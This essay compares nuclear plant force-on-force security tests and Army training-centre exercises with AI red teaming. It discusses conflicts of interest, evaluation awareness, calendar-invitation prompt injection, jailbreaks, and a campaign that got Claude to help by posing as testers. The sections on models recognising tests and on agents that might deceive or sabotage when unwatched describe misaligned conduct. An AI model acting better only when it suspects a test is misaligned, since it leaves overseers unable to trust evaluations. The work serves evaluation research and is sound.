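The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards at civilian nuclear plants in "force-on-force" exercises. Mock attackers try to reach the equipment that prevents a meltdown and pretend to destroy it. The NRC's threat model, the "design basis threat", describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat.

Before 2001 the attackers came from the industry and the police, and some were guards at the plant being tested. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) writes that the NRC supplied them, but the agency's inspector general and its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* contradict him. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, also reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed. If the NRC's account is right, attackers drawn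 largely from the industry still won almost half the time, even though plants had strengthened their defences before the tests.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC held trial exercises and found that some mock attackers fought poorly, so it wanted a better trained and more consistent force. The industry objected that a single permanent team would eventually become more capable than the design basis threat. The record of the regiment at Fort Irwin suggests this worry was reasonable, although the objection also served the interests of companies that did not want to lose the exercises.

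According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), NRC staff gave the commissioners five options but did not mention that DOE had offered to supply the attackers. The inspector general thought they should have mentioned it. DOE would probably have hired the attackers from Wackenhut Services, which guarded Y-12 but no power plants. The commissioners chose instead to let the industry recruit and train a force to NRC standards. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobbying group, awarded the contract to Wackenhut Services' parent company, whose guards protected about half of the country's nuclear power plants.

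The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wrote to the NRC's chairman that this was more than "the proverbial fox guarding the henhouse". It said Wackenhut guarded 30 of 64 plants and cited the 2003 tests at Y-12. Another critic warned that Wackenhut's attackers could deliberately lose to Wackenhut's guards. An NRC official worried that at the other plants, the attackers might fight harder to embarrass a competitor.

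The NRC, NEI and Wackenhut relied on four main safeguards:

- The manager of the attackers reported to Wackenhut's chief executive, not to the head of its nuclear guards.
- Wackenhut recruited attackers from other security companies as well, and they made up about a third of the force.
- Nobody attacked the plant where they normally worked.
- The NRC chose the targets, approved the attack plans and judged the result, and its contractors followed the attackers throughout.

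The inspector general thought NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps to separate the attackers from the guards, but found that nobody could guarantee complete separation. Wackenhut's commitments were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. NEI could check which plants the attackers came from, but had to take the chief executive's word about who reported to whom. In March 2006 the attackers' manager, who knew the schedule, moved to another operations job at Wackenhut.

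The NRC had also handed out its schedule earlier than necessary. One plant official tried to learn the date of a test as early as possible, and an industry employee on loan to NEI may have supplied it. Still, the inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that guards knew the attack plans.

GAO, which investigates government programmes for Congress, watched three security inspections at nuclear plants and reported in March 2006 that guards might accidentally get clues about the mock attacks. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have revealed the targets. At another plant, guards could see the attackers getting into position. Attacks usually began soon after the agreed start time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also gives plants 8 to 12 weeks' notice, for safety and so that they can provide one set of guards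 for the exercise and another for real security.

The plants also supplied the controllers, who followed each participant and helped run the exercise. One plant used volunteers with no security background. The NRC had to inspect that plant again, partly because the controllers were poorly trained and partly because of problems with the lasers.

The NRC's control over the targets and the scoring was probably the most valuable safeguard. A Wackenhut attacker who wanted to lose would have had to lose convincingly in front of an NRC contractor. But such control does not stop guards from noticing where the attackers are standing.

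### Letting plants test themselves

The industry still manages the attackers. NEI runs one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra run another. In 2025 the guards clearly failed in two of 33 exercises, according to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. In one other exercise, they saved the reactor but let the attackers "destroy" part of the target.

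In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to have the plants run much more of the programme. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), plants will first get a larger role in writing the attack scenarios. After the 2026–2028 inspection cycle, the NRC will observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself, and it plans to stop providing the laser equipment and the mock attackers. It will also drop labels such as "effective" and "ineffective". NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the cost of the revised security inspections at about half the previous level.

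In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes. He said the NRC would still choose the target and involving plants would "add realism" because their staff know the buildings best. He also expected that without the labels, both sides would think more about what they could learn and less about who had won. Lyman, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), called the future exercises "akin to a professional wrestling match" and argues that they will violate a 2005 law that requires the NRC to run the tests.

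Groom has a point about realism, because a real attacker might have help from someone who works at the plant. The mock attacks that GAO watched in the 2000s included such an insider. But the NRC could learn about a building by questioning the plant's staff, without letting the plant run the exercise.

The NRC staff's own background paper makes the plan harder to defend. The staff list three protections against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standardised laser equipment, and scenarios that the NRC writes. They acknowledge that the plant-run exercises they already observe have none of these. They also report that mock attacks still reveal weaknesses that inspectors cannot find by reading security plans. The NRC has until June 2028 to explain how the transition will work, so it could still add protections.

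### Who employs AI red teams

An AI developer can get its attackers from its own staff, paid outsiders, a government institute or an open bounty. In all four cases, the developer normally decides whether to delay the release.

Managers set the scope of an in-house team's work and decide what to publish. The team usually has the best access to the model and the people who built it. But if it finds a serious problem the week before a launch, it can only recommend a delay to managers who may badly want to launch.

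A contract determines what paid outsiders can test and whether they can publish, and they also have to think about getting the next one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outside assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their access to future models. Researchers without a contract are not much freer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that people who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

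A government institute depends on the developer for access, though not for money. Britain's AISI publishes its own findings, but it is not a regulator and cannot block a release. What it tests can also depend on the developer, as when OpenAI supplied the malicious requests.

Bounties attract attackers with a clear financial reason to succeed, which employees may lack. But the company writes the rules and decides who has won. Anthropic chose the forbidden questions in both early tests of its classifiers and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. Participants may publish only what the bounty's rules allow.

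Wackenhut had an obvious conflict of interest, but a regulator chose its targets, approved its plans and scored the result. A developer that tests its own model does all of this itself and often supplies the attackers too, so the Wackenhut arrangement looks fairly independent by comparison.

Some proposals would give outside testers more protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and the evaluator agree on access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection before a review begins, which would make it harder for the developer to restrict access after a worrying result. A contract should be easier to enforce than Wackenhut's voluntary promises, but an evaluator that hopes to work with the company again may hesitate to enforce it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) therefore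 considers ways to separate the people who pay for an evaluation from those who carry it out, including a fund to pay evaluators.

### "They want the blue team to win"

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) provides the best evidence of what can go wrong inside organisations. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did AI red teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, testing firms, universities and government projects.

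One interviewee worked for a firm that tested other companies' systems. On the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders, the "blue team", win to avoid trouble later. Another interviewee's team attacked weather-prediction software and found that it could pause the sensors connected to the AI. Managers at first liked the team's fake disaster reports, which they thought might work as publicity, but they ordered the attacks to stop when they understood how serious the flaw was. "They want the blue team to win," he said. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it was part of the system's basic design.

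Timing explains much of this pressure. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, a serious finding that might have been welcome a few months earlier meant expensive repairs and a late product.

Other restrictions were milder. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use those terms. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second-worst in the industry on AI safety, because regulators would notice only the worst. Such a company has little reason to look for harms that regulators have not listed.

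The testers were often in a weak position to object. One government project set six junior red teamers against 17 senior engineers, and another organisation's entire red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Familiarity can also make attackers less inventive. One interviewee thought in-house red teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for flaws in places those colleagues had already considered. GPT-Red benefited from practising on its targets, but it was rewarded for succeeding and had no relationships with colleagues to maintain.

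Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social media and personal referrals, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews show that managers sometimes tell red teams to lose, but not how often. They are also weak evidence about companies in other countries, since the lists of sensitive terms, for example, may largely reflect Chinese regulation.

### What the law requires

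Laws now require some testing and auditing, but little of it has to involve an independent attacker. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and also focuses on published frameworks and incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

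Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But an auditor can check a company's records and procedures without trying to break a model.

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, but the developer's own staff can do this testing. A voluntary code of practice adds independent external evaluation, at least when the developer can find qualified evaluators. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers who follow the code are presumed to comply with the Act, but Meta and Chinese AI companies have not signed it.

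Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). This is the closest of these legal arrangements to the NRC's traditional role, because the same public body can organise a test and act on the result. However, having this power does not commit the Commission to attacking every new model.

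### Models that recognise a test

The guards at Y-12 learned about the attacks from other people, but a model can sometimes work out from the test material itself that it is being tested. For example, the user may be implausibly careless, or the company's files may contain only the documents that the scenario needs. If the model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the result will be misleadingly good, as it was at Y-12.

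One way to measure evaluation awareness is to read a model's written reasoning and look for remarks about being tested. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a second language model grades these remarks. Even a hedged guess such as "this might be a test" counts. A grade of 5 means the model recognises the test with reasonable confidence, and a 6 means it is confident. This method misses a model that notices the test but does not mention it.

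Researchers can also ask a model to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, as Needham and colleagues did in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. These scores don't show whether a model would consider whether it was being tested if nobody asked.

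Such scores are sensitive to details of the method. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that recent models can often recognise evaluations, but that their ranking can change depending on which model wrote the transcripts of ordinary use. The choice of that model accounted for about 11% of the variation in the measurements. A question that drew out one model's awareness well could leave another scoring near chance. Comparing scores from different studies is therefore a poor way to measure how much awareness grew between 2025 and 2026.

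There is better evidence that tests look different from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared real traffic with traditional alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Signs of evaluation awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in the tests.

Test awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. When AISI replayed the scenario from its July 2026 incident, newer Claude models attacked outsiders less often, but their output also described the scenario as a test more often. The newer models may be safer, better at detecting tests, or both.

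The size of the distortion depends on whether the model acts on its suspicion. Suppose it recognises a share *d* of tests and wrongly suspects a test in a share *f* of ordinary use. It misbehaves at a rate *s* when it suspects a test and at a rate *u* when it does not. If the tests and ordinary use offer the same opportunities to misbehave, then

rate in ordinary use − rate in tests = (d − f) × (u − s)

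For example, a model might recognise 80% of tests and mistake 1% of ordinary conversations for tests. If it misbehaves 10% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test, it will misbehave in 2% of tests and 9.9% of ordinary conversations. But if it misbehaves equally often whether it is unsuspecting (*u*) or suspicious (*s*), even recognising every test won't change the result.

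### Making tests harder to recognise

The formula suggests making *d* smaller, so that tests look more like ordinary use. To do this, researchers need to know what reveals to a model that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the task from clues in the environment. AISI collected records of its staff using Claude Code for real work, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks in its testing environment. If a model treats a task as a possible test only in the testing environment, the clues come from the environment rather than the task.

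Clues in the task matter less if the same task also occurs in real use. A model that suspects a test whenever someone asks it to handle secret files will be just as suspicious when a real employee asks, so the test can still be a reasonable guide to how the model will behave.

Other methods reuse real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes simulated deployments, in which a new model encounters situations taken from real use. Signs of awareness in these simulations stayed within 2.6 times the rate in real traffic, far closer than in traditional tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that developers can build such simulations by removing identifying details from a conversation, cutting it off partway and letting the new model write the next reply. It also describes LURE, which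 replays a record of an agent's real work and adds the test at the end.

Replayed conversations mostly contain what users already do. A chance to sabotage a safety experiment may never come up in them, so testers have to invent one, and the invented part may reveal to the model that it is being tested. One remedy is for the program that writes the test to draft each step, get feedback on how realistic it is, and revise it before the model sees it.

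More realistic tests may make a model look safer. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* cites work on Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. An artificial test may therefore exaggerate a danger, perhaps because the model treats it as a game or follows the hints. The Gemini tests changed both the environment and the nudges, so the low rate may be due as much to the reduced nudging as to the realism.

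### Where the comparison with guards fails

Nobody warned the model about the test, but the test itself contains clues, much as the guards saw the attackers taking up their positions. Separating the testers from the defenders, as Wackenhut did, would not remove those clues.

Guards presumably want to stop every attack, real or simulated, and a leak about which wall the attackers will come over makes them better at it. Suspecting a test, by contrast, gives a model no information about how to resist a clever jailbreak. It changes the result only if it makes the model more or less willing to do something.

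Evaluation awareness is a smaller problem in tests of safeguards. A request for a weapons recipe looks much the same from a tester as from a criminal, so a model that refuses one out of suspicion will probably refuse the other. Separate filters on inputs and outputs can stop a request whether or not the model suspects anything. But a model that is less cautious when it believes it is being tested gives attackers a reason to pose as testers. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude to help partly by claiming to be testing defences.

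Evaluation awareness matters most when the model's own conduct is under test. A developer may want to know whether an agent would deceive its users or sabotage its work when nobody is checking. A test can't show this if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, and such a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in use.

The inspectors at Y-12 could only interview guards about tests that were already over, but AI researchers can run the same model through the same scenario thousands of times, adding or removing one clue at a time. If the model's behaviour stays the same whether or not the scenario looks like a test, whether it classifies the scenario as a test probably does not matter much.

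## Using the same attacks to train and to measure

When the US Army asked Congress for money to build the National Training Center, it promised that mock battles in the desert would give brigades realistic training that was impossible at home and give the Army objective data on how well its units, weapons and tactics worked. Similarly, AI developers often want a red team to provide both attacks to train the model on and evidence of how well the model resists attack.

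GAO's *Army Training* (1986), a congressional audit of the centre's first years, concluded that the Army had clearly provided the realistic training but not the objective measurement.

### What the audits found

The Army had spent more than $385 million developing the centre. About $76 million of this paid for instruments to record the battles, and running them had cost another $42 million by autumn 1985. Commanders told GAO that their visits had changed how they trained at home. After one infantry battalion's visit, its commander made the soldiers practise breaching barriers, which they had learned how to do but had never practised.

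The instruments lost track of vehicles in valleys and trenches. They failed to record some shots and hits, miscounted how often weapons fired, and displayed active vehicles as destroyed. Chapman's official Army history, *The Origins and Development of the National Training Center, 1976-1984* (1992), adds that vehicles "killed" by a laser often kept moving and shooting. Estimates of how often the system matched a hit to the right weapon ranged from about 30% to 60%.

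The Army had also not decided what it wanted to measure. It had planned to have performance standards ready by June 1981, but the centre opened the next month without them. Units in 1985 had problems in many of the same areas as units in 1981. The centre's officials said some of these had become less severe, but GAO could not confirm this from the records.

These are mostly faults of equipment and planning, so they do not show that training and measurement conflict. A camera that could see into a trench would not have made the training worse. But the Army's priorities help explain why the faults lasted. Its regulation for the centre made training "paramount" and data collection secondary, and the Pentagon repeated this in its reply to the audit. Chapman observes that the errors bothered analysts more than soldiers, who could react to the enemy in front of them whatever the computer recorded.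 The instruments were useful enough for reviewing a battle with the unit that had fought it, so the Army could neglect measurement without losing much of the training.

Five years later, GAO's *Army Training* (1991) used results from the training centres to check how units rated themselves. All seven battalions it studied did worse at a centre than their home evaluations and readiness reports had suggested. Five had reported that they needed at most 14 more days of training to be ready for every mission. The commander of one of these five rated it as trained to react to a chemical attack, but 114 of the 125 soldiers observed did not react properly.

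So the centres could expose overrated units even without good instruments. Some Army training officials objected that the opposing forces were tougher than any enemy the units were likely to meet. This is a reasonable objection to judging a battalion by whether it won. It matters much less when judging whether soldiers use gas masks correctly, since a soldier who puts one on wrongly is in danger from any enemy that uses gas.

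By 1999 the Army was spending about $1 billion a year on training at three such centres. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1999) surveyed battalion commanders, and 83% of those who replied said the exercises had been very useful for improving their units. The data had hardly improved. Each centre had its own contractor and software, and 90% of the instrument data never reached the Army office responsible for drawing lessons from it. That office could not have read the files if it had received them. The Army did not fund a 1995 plan to solve this, which would have cost about $2 million.

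The 1999 audit also found a conflict between training and measurement. Because many units arrived badly prepared, the centres limited the enemy's chemical weapons, mines and artillery. Enemy scouts could use artillery to destroy only a set number of vehicles at night, so that the visiting unit would have enough left to begin its mission in the morning. This makes sense as training, but an Army official told GAO that many commanders went home with an unrealistically high opinion of their units. Anyone comparing two battalions' results would also have to allow for any difference in the limits they faced.

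### Fear of a report card

Measurement can also go wrong when people expect their superiors to judge them by it. In December 1983 the Army's Combined Arms Center, which had the job of drawing lessons from the battles, successfully tested a way to score units in one of the eight battle scenarios, but it never extended the method to the other seven. Officials who arrived later told GAO they did not know why, but guessed that the scores had looked too much like a verdict on each unit. They said the Army did not want to compare units because commanders might then hide known weaknesses. Officials at the training centre blamed a lack of resources and said another agency had taken over the work. The episode is therefore weak evidence that anyone hid weaknesses.

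There is better evidence that senior officers feared this. In early 1984 General William Richardson, the head of TRADOC, worried that the after-action review might become "a final report card on a battalion commander". To prevent comparisons, the centre made only one copy of each unit's tapes and gave it to the unit. Researchers received written results with the names removed. These limits protected commanders' careers but made it harder for other units to learn. One battalion commander preparing for a visit complained to Chapman's sources that he could not find out whom to ask for advice.

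Bad publicity also restricted learning. After a summary of units' weaknesses reached the press, one newspaper wrote that American troops had been "easily defeated by mock Soviet forces". The command in charge of the units then limited who could read later summaries, over Richardson's objections.

The clearest evidence of changed behaviour concerns the evaluators. For the 1991 report, officers at several units told GAO that evaluators at home bases often left serious weaknesses out of their formal reports to avoid damaging a commander's career. The evaluators discussed the weaknesses with him informally instead, so he could still learn from his mistakes, but his superiors received a flattering report. GAO did not count how often this happened.

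Commanders also prepared specially for the centres, even without a formal grade. Units due to visit got priority for resources, and the Army delayed routine transfers until they returned. The commander of one battalion that was not preparing for a visit said it had done no manoeuvre training at platoon level or above for eight months. In one artillery battalion, nearly 60% of the soldiers in key leadership positions left soon after its visit. Preparing for a visit was legitimate and good training in itself, but the centres were measuring units at their best, shortly before many of their leaders moved on.

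GAO recommended using the centres' results as the starting point for readiness reports. The Pentagon refused because a unit visited a centre only about once during a commander's two-year tour, so the results would go out of date. GAO later reported that the Army was revising the packages of results that units took home but would not base readiness reports on them. The high turnover that GAO found supports the Pentagon's objection. Because the Army never introduced formal grading at the centres, these audits cannot show how commanders would have responded to it.

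Some pressure may even have helped. Colonel Larry Word, a senior observer at the National Training Center, thought commanders would not change their training at home without it. He described a division commander who threw away a five-year training plan after his first battalion came back from the center.

### Why the aims conflict

One set of attacks is unlikely to meet all the needs of both training and measurement. A trainer wants attacks at the edge of the defender's ability, and wants to repeat them, explain what went wrong, and adjust them as the defender improves. Someone measuring the defender wants attacks that represent the real threat, are new to the defender, and stay the same from one test to the next.

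The clash is clearest when trainers adjust the difficulty. Suppose the defender's chance of winning depends only on its skill *s* and the difficulty *d* of the attack:

P(defender wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − s))

Against an enemy of difficulty 2, a brigade with a skill of 1 would win 27% of its battles and a brigade with a skill of 3 would win 73%. If trainers instead give each brigade an enemy that matches its skill, *d* equals *s* and both brigades win half the time. Trainers then can't tell from the win rate which brigade is better.

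Two Army officers, Jon Bate and Theo Lipsky, met this problem when they compiled data on 56 battles at the National Training Center for Modern War Institute's *A Clearer Mirror*. They compared each battalion's rating of its own training, made in the months before its visit, with the scores observers gave it there. The correlation was practically zero (−0.009). The battalions' ratings may still have been accurate, because the centre often changes the intensity of the opposing force to suit the unit, and the officers had no data on these changes. If better battalions faced tougher enemies, their scores would have looked more like everyone else's. The sample was also small, as the officers acknowledge.

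A test can still measure performance when its difficulty changes, as long as someone records the difficulty. A high jumper keeps going until the bar is too high, and the result is the highest bar cleared rather than the share of successful jumps. AISI does something similar when it reports how many hours its experts need to break a model's safeguards. The number of hours can keep rising even if the experts always succeed. An army would find this harder, because there is no obvious way to work out how many extra mines equal one more artillery battery.

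Repetition causes a different problem, as GAO's *National Guard* (1991) illustrates. The Army activated three National Guard brigades for the Gulf War but never sent them. One had trained repeatedly on an outdated firing range, where its crews learned the positions and distances of the targets and got little practice finding them. A good score on that range therefore partly reflected memory, which would not help in a war. But all three brigades had trouble meeting the Army's gunnery standards, and GAO listed the range as only one of four causes. Another was that crews had only one chance every two years to qualify with live ammunition.

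Testing a model with a familiar attack is fair if real attackers will use it too. Old jailbreaks stay on internet forums for years, and a developer needs to know whether they still work. Measurement doesn't always require realistic attacks. To find out whether this year's model resists a strange kind of attack better than last year's did, a developer can use attacks that no criminal would try, though it can't conclude much about criminals from the result.

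Keeping attacks at the edge of the defender's ability matters more when training soldiers than when training models. A battalion that loses all its vehicles in the first hour cannot practise much else that day. But if an attack works on a model every time, the developer can still write the response it wanted and train the model on that. Difficulty matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so it learns little from an attack that always succeeds or always fails.

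Measurement requires comparable tests and attacks that defenders don't already know, but these requirements also conflict with each other. If the attacks stay the same, defenders eventually get to know them. The National Training Center changed its scenarios for each exercise so that returning soldiers would face something new, but this made it harder to tell whether a unit had improved. One compromise is to keep the method constant instead of the attacks. For example, a developer could give equally skilled testers the same access to each new model for the same number of hours, and let them choose what to try.

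The conflict between training and measuring is therefore strongest after an attack has been used once. A brigade can fight a battle as a test and then learn exactly what it did wrong. The only drawback is that the same battle can't be used to test that brigade again.

### A failure rate of 2%, or 9.6%

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a developer has trained its model to resist every kind of attack that its red team found. The model now fails on 2% of attempts that use these known kinds and on 40% of attempts that use new kinds. If a fifth of real attempts use new kinds, the true failure rate is

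0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 1.6% + 8% = 9.6%

If the developer tests the model again using only the known kinds, it will report 2%, about a fifth of the true rate.

The training may still have been a great success. Suppose that before it, the model failed on 30% of attempts with the known kinds of attack and 45% with the new ones. Its true failure rate would have been 33%, so training would have cut it by about 70%. But it would still be wrong for the developer to publish 2% as the model's failure rate.

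Running thousands more of the known attacks would make the 2% more precise but would not help, because most of the remaining failures come from the new kinds. Attackers may also switch to new kinds when the old methods stop working. If half of their attempts use new kinds, the failure rate rises to 21%, although the model has not changed.

To estimate the true rate, the developer needs to know how often the model fails on new kinds of attack and how common those attacks are. It can investigate the first by testing the model on attacks it kept out of training. The second is harder to estimate because reports of misuse cover only attackers who were caught.

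### How AI developers reuse attacks

Suppose testers find that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation make a company's email assistant forward a private file. The developer can write the response it wanted and add it to the training data, perhaps with hundreds of variations. It can also use the invitation to train a separate filter. And it can keep the original attack as a regression test, run on every later version of the assistant to check that the weakness has not come back.

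The filter may add less protection than it seems to. Wang and colleagues point out that combining a model's own safeguards with an external filter may not help if both miss the same harms. They recommend testing each safeguard separately as well as in realistic conditions. If the model and the filter were both trained on the same calendar invitations, a new trick may get past both, and a test with the old invitations would not reveal this.

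OpenAI reuses old jailbreaks alongside new attacks. It reported that GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests. Astra may resist jailbreaks better in general, or it may have become familiar with the kinds of attack in the set. Readers can't tell which without knowing whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar attacks.

Public lists of forbidden requests have this problem even if the developer never deliberately trains on them. For instance, a new model's training data may include ordinary web pages that contain the requests in HarmBench.

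### Does the training carry over?

Published tests suggest that training a model against some attacks also protects it against others, but unevenly. Safety training in English carried over to three other languages in Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models, but training against single-message jailbreaks has not protected models in longer conversations. MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains a model on examples of prompt injection, almost always failed once researchers adapted their attacks to it.

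In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 almost never failed against direct prompt injections by GPT-Red, the attack program that helped train it, but it failed between 11% and nearly half of the time on material that OpenAI had kept out of its training. The gap probably overstates how badly the training carried over, because OpenAI chose some of this material for its difficulty. Still, the 40% in the invented example is within that range.

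Results from image recognition suggest that the 2% for known kinds may be optimistic. Researchers in that field often study a simple threat, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture so that a program misclassifies it. Wang and colleagues note that this problem remains unsolved more than a decade after its discovery. Even on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the best defences do much worse on altered pictures than on ordinary ones. Training can therefore leave a large weakness even when researchers have defined the attack precisely.

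### Holding attacks back

The most direct remedy is to keep some of the red team's attacks out of training and use them only for measurement. It matters a great deal which attacks the developer holds back. Suppose the red team has 200 successful attacks of ten kinds. If the developer holds back 50 at random, they will probably include all ten kinds, and the model will have trained on similar attacks. The measured failure rate will then be close to the rate for known kinds. To estimate the rate for new kinds, the developer has to hold back every attack of, say, two or three kinds.

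Small samples also give rough estimates. If 20 of the 50 attacks succeed against the retrained model, the measured failure rate is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because attacks of the same kind tend to succeed or fail together. All 50 attacks had worked on the earlier model, so they are probably harder to resist than a typical attempt by a criminal.

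The most serious drawback of holding attacks back from training is the risk to safety. Each held-back attack exposes a weakness that the developer knows about and has chosen not to train away. If customers are already using the model, someone else may find the same weakness. The developer can limit this risk by measuring the new version once with the held-back attacks before release, then adding them to the training data and collecting new ones to measure the next version.

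A developer that measures more than once can also partly fit a model to the held-back attacks without training on them, for example by testing 20 versions and releasing the one with the best score. That score will tend to be too good, because some versions will have done well by luck.

### Fresh attackers and separate teams

A developer can instead hire new attackers for each release and let them study the new model. This keeps the attacks fresh but makes results harder to compare across releases. In one of Anthropic's bounties, participants missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found. If a developer hired weaker attackers this year than last, its model would appear to have improved.

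One solution is to have the new attackers test both the old and new models without telling them which is which. An army could not do this, since last year's brigade no longer exists in the same form. An AI developer can, but must pay for roughly twice as much testing. Since a single universal jailbreak can take 27 hours to find, thorough human testing of two models could easily take weeks.

Another option is to have one team find attacks for training and another do the measuring. The measuring team can then keep its attacks secret until it has finished. But the training team may waste time rediscovering weaknesses the measuring team has already found, much as the battalion commander could not learn from units that had visited the National Training Center before him. Secrecy can also fail, as it did with the inspectors' written test at Y-12.

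In the Modern War Institute article, Bate and Lipsky discuss Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to chase a good score. They suggest making the data anonymous immediately and assuring units that it will not affect their evaluations. This would work well for questions about the whole Army, such as whether units with more experienced leaders fight better, but it would not help a general choose which brigade to send to war. Anonymous safety scores would likewise not help a customer choose an AI model.

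They also propose choosing measures that are hard to improve without doing something useful. If the Army counts working trucks and commanders respond by repairing their trucks, the Army gets what it wanted. For an email assistant, the share of new attacks that get customer records out of the company is a better measure than the share of prompts on an old list that the assistant refuses.

### One exercise, two uses

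The easiest precaution is for the developer to write down, before testing begins, whether it will use the results for training, measurement or both, which attacks will count, who may change the difficulty, and when testing will stop. The developer then cannot easily present a successful training session as proof of safety. The plan makes testing less flexible, because testers who discover a promising attack halfway through may have to finish the planned test before pursuing it. It also doesn't solve the problem of testing with familiar attacks.

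A single exercise can both train and measure if its staff keep the measurement data separate from the training data. A brigade's visit to the National Training Center in the 1980s lasted about 14 days and included about eight battle scenarios. The centre could have used a standard opposing force in the first battle, recorded the result as a measurement, and then adjusted the opposing force freely for the rest of the visit. A weak brigade might have learned little from that first battle, but most of its time would have gone to training suited to its level.

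The Army would have learned little about a brigade from one battle, since luck and weather can decide a fight. *Conducting Warfighting Experiments at the National Training Center* (Grossman, 1995), a briefing for the RAND Corporation, described the centre as a significant source of data on how new equipment might perform in combat, but warned that gaps in its database and the statistical problems of relying on a single visit would limit the data's usefulness. Averaging results from the first battles of 50 brigades would have reduced the effect of luck, so the Army might have learned whether its brigades were improving overall, but not how to rank them.

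AI developers can separate training from measurement more easily than armies can. Soldiers learn from every battle, even when it isn't meant as training. A model with no memory of earlier conversations learns nothing from a test unless the developer trains it on the results. The developer's staff do remember the results, and may design the next safeguard around them. But they can still use every attack for both purposes if they measure and record the result before training, and find new attacks for the next measurement.
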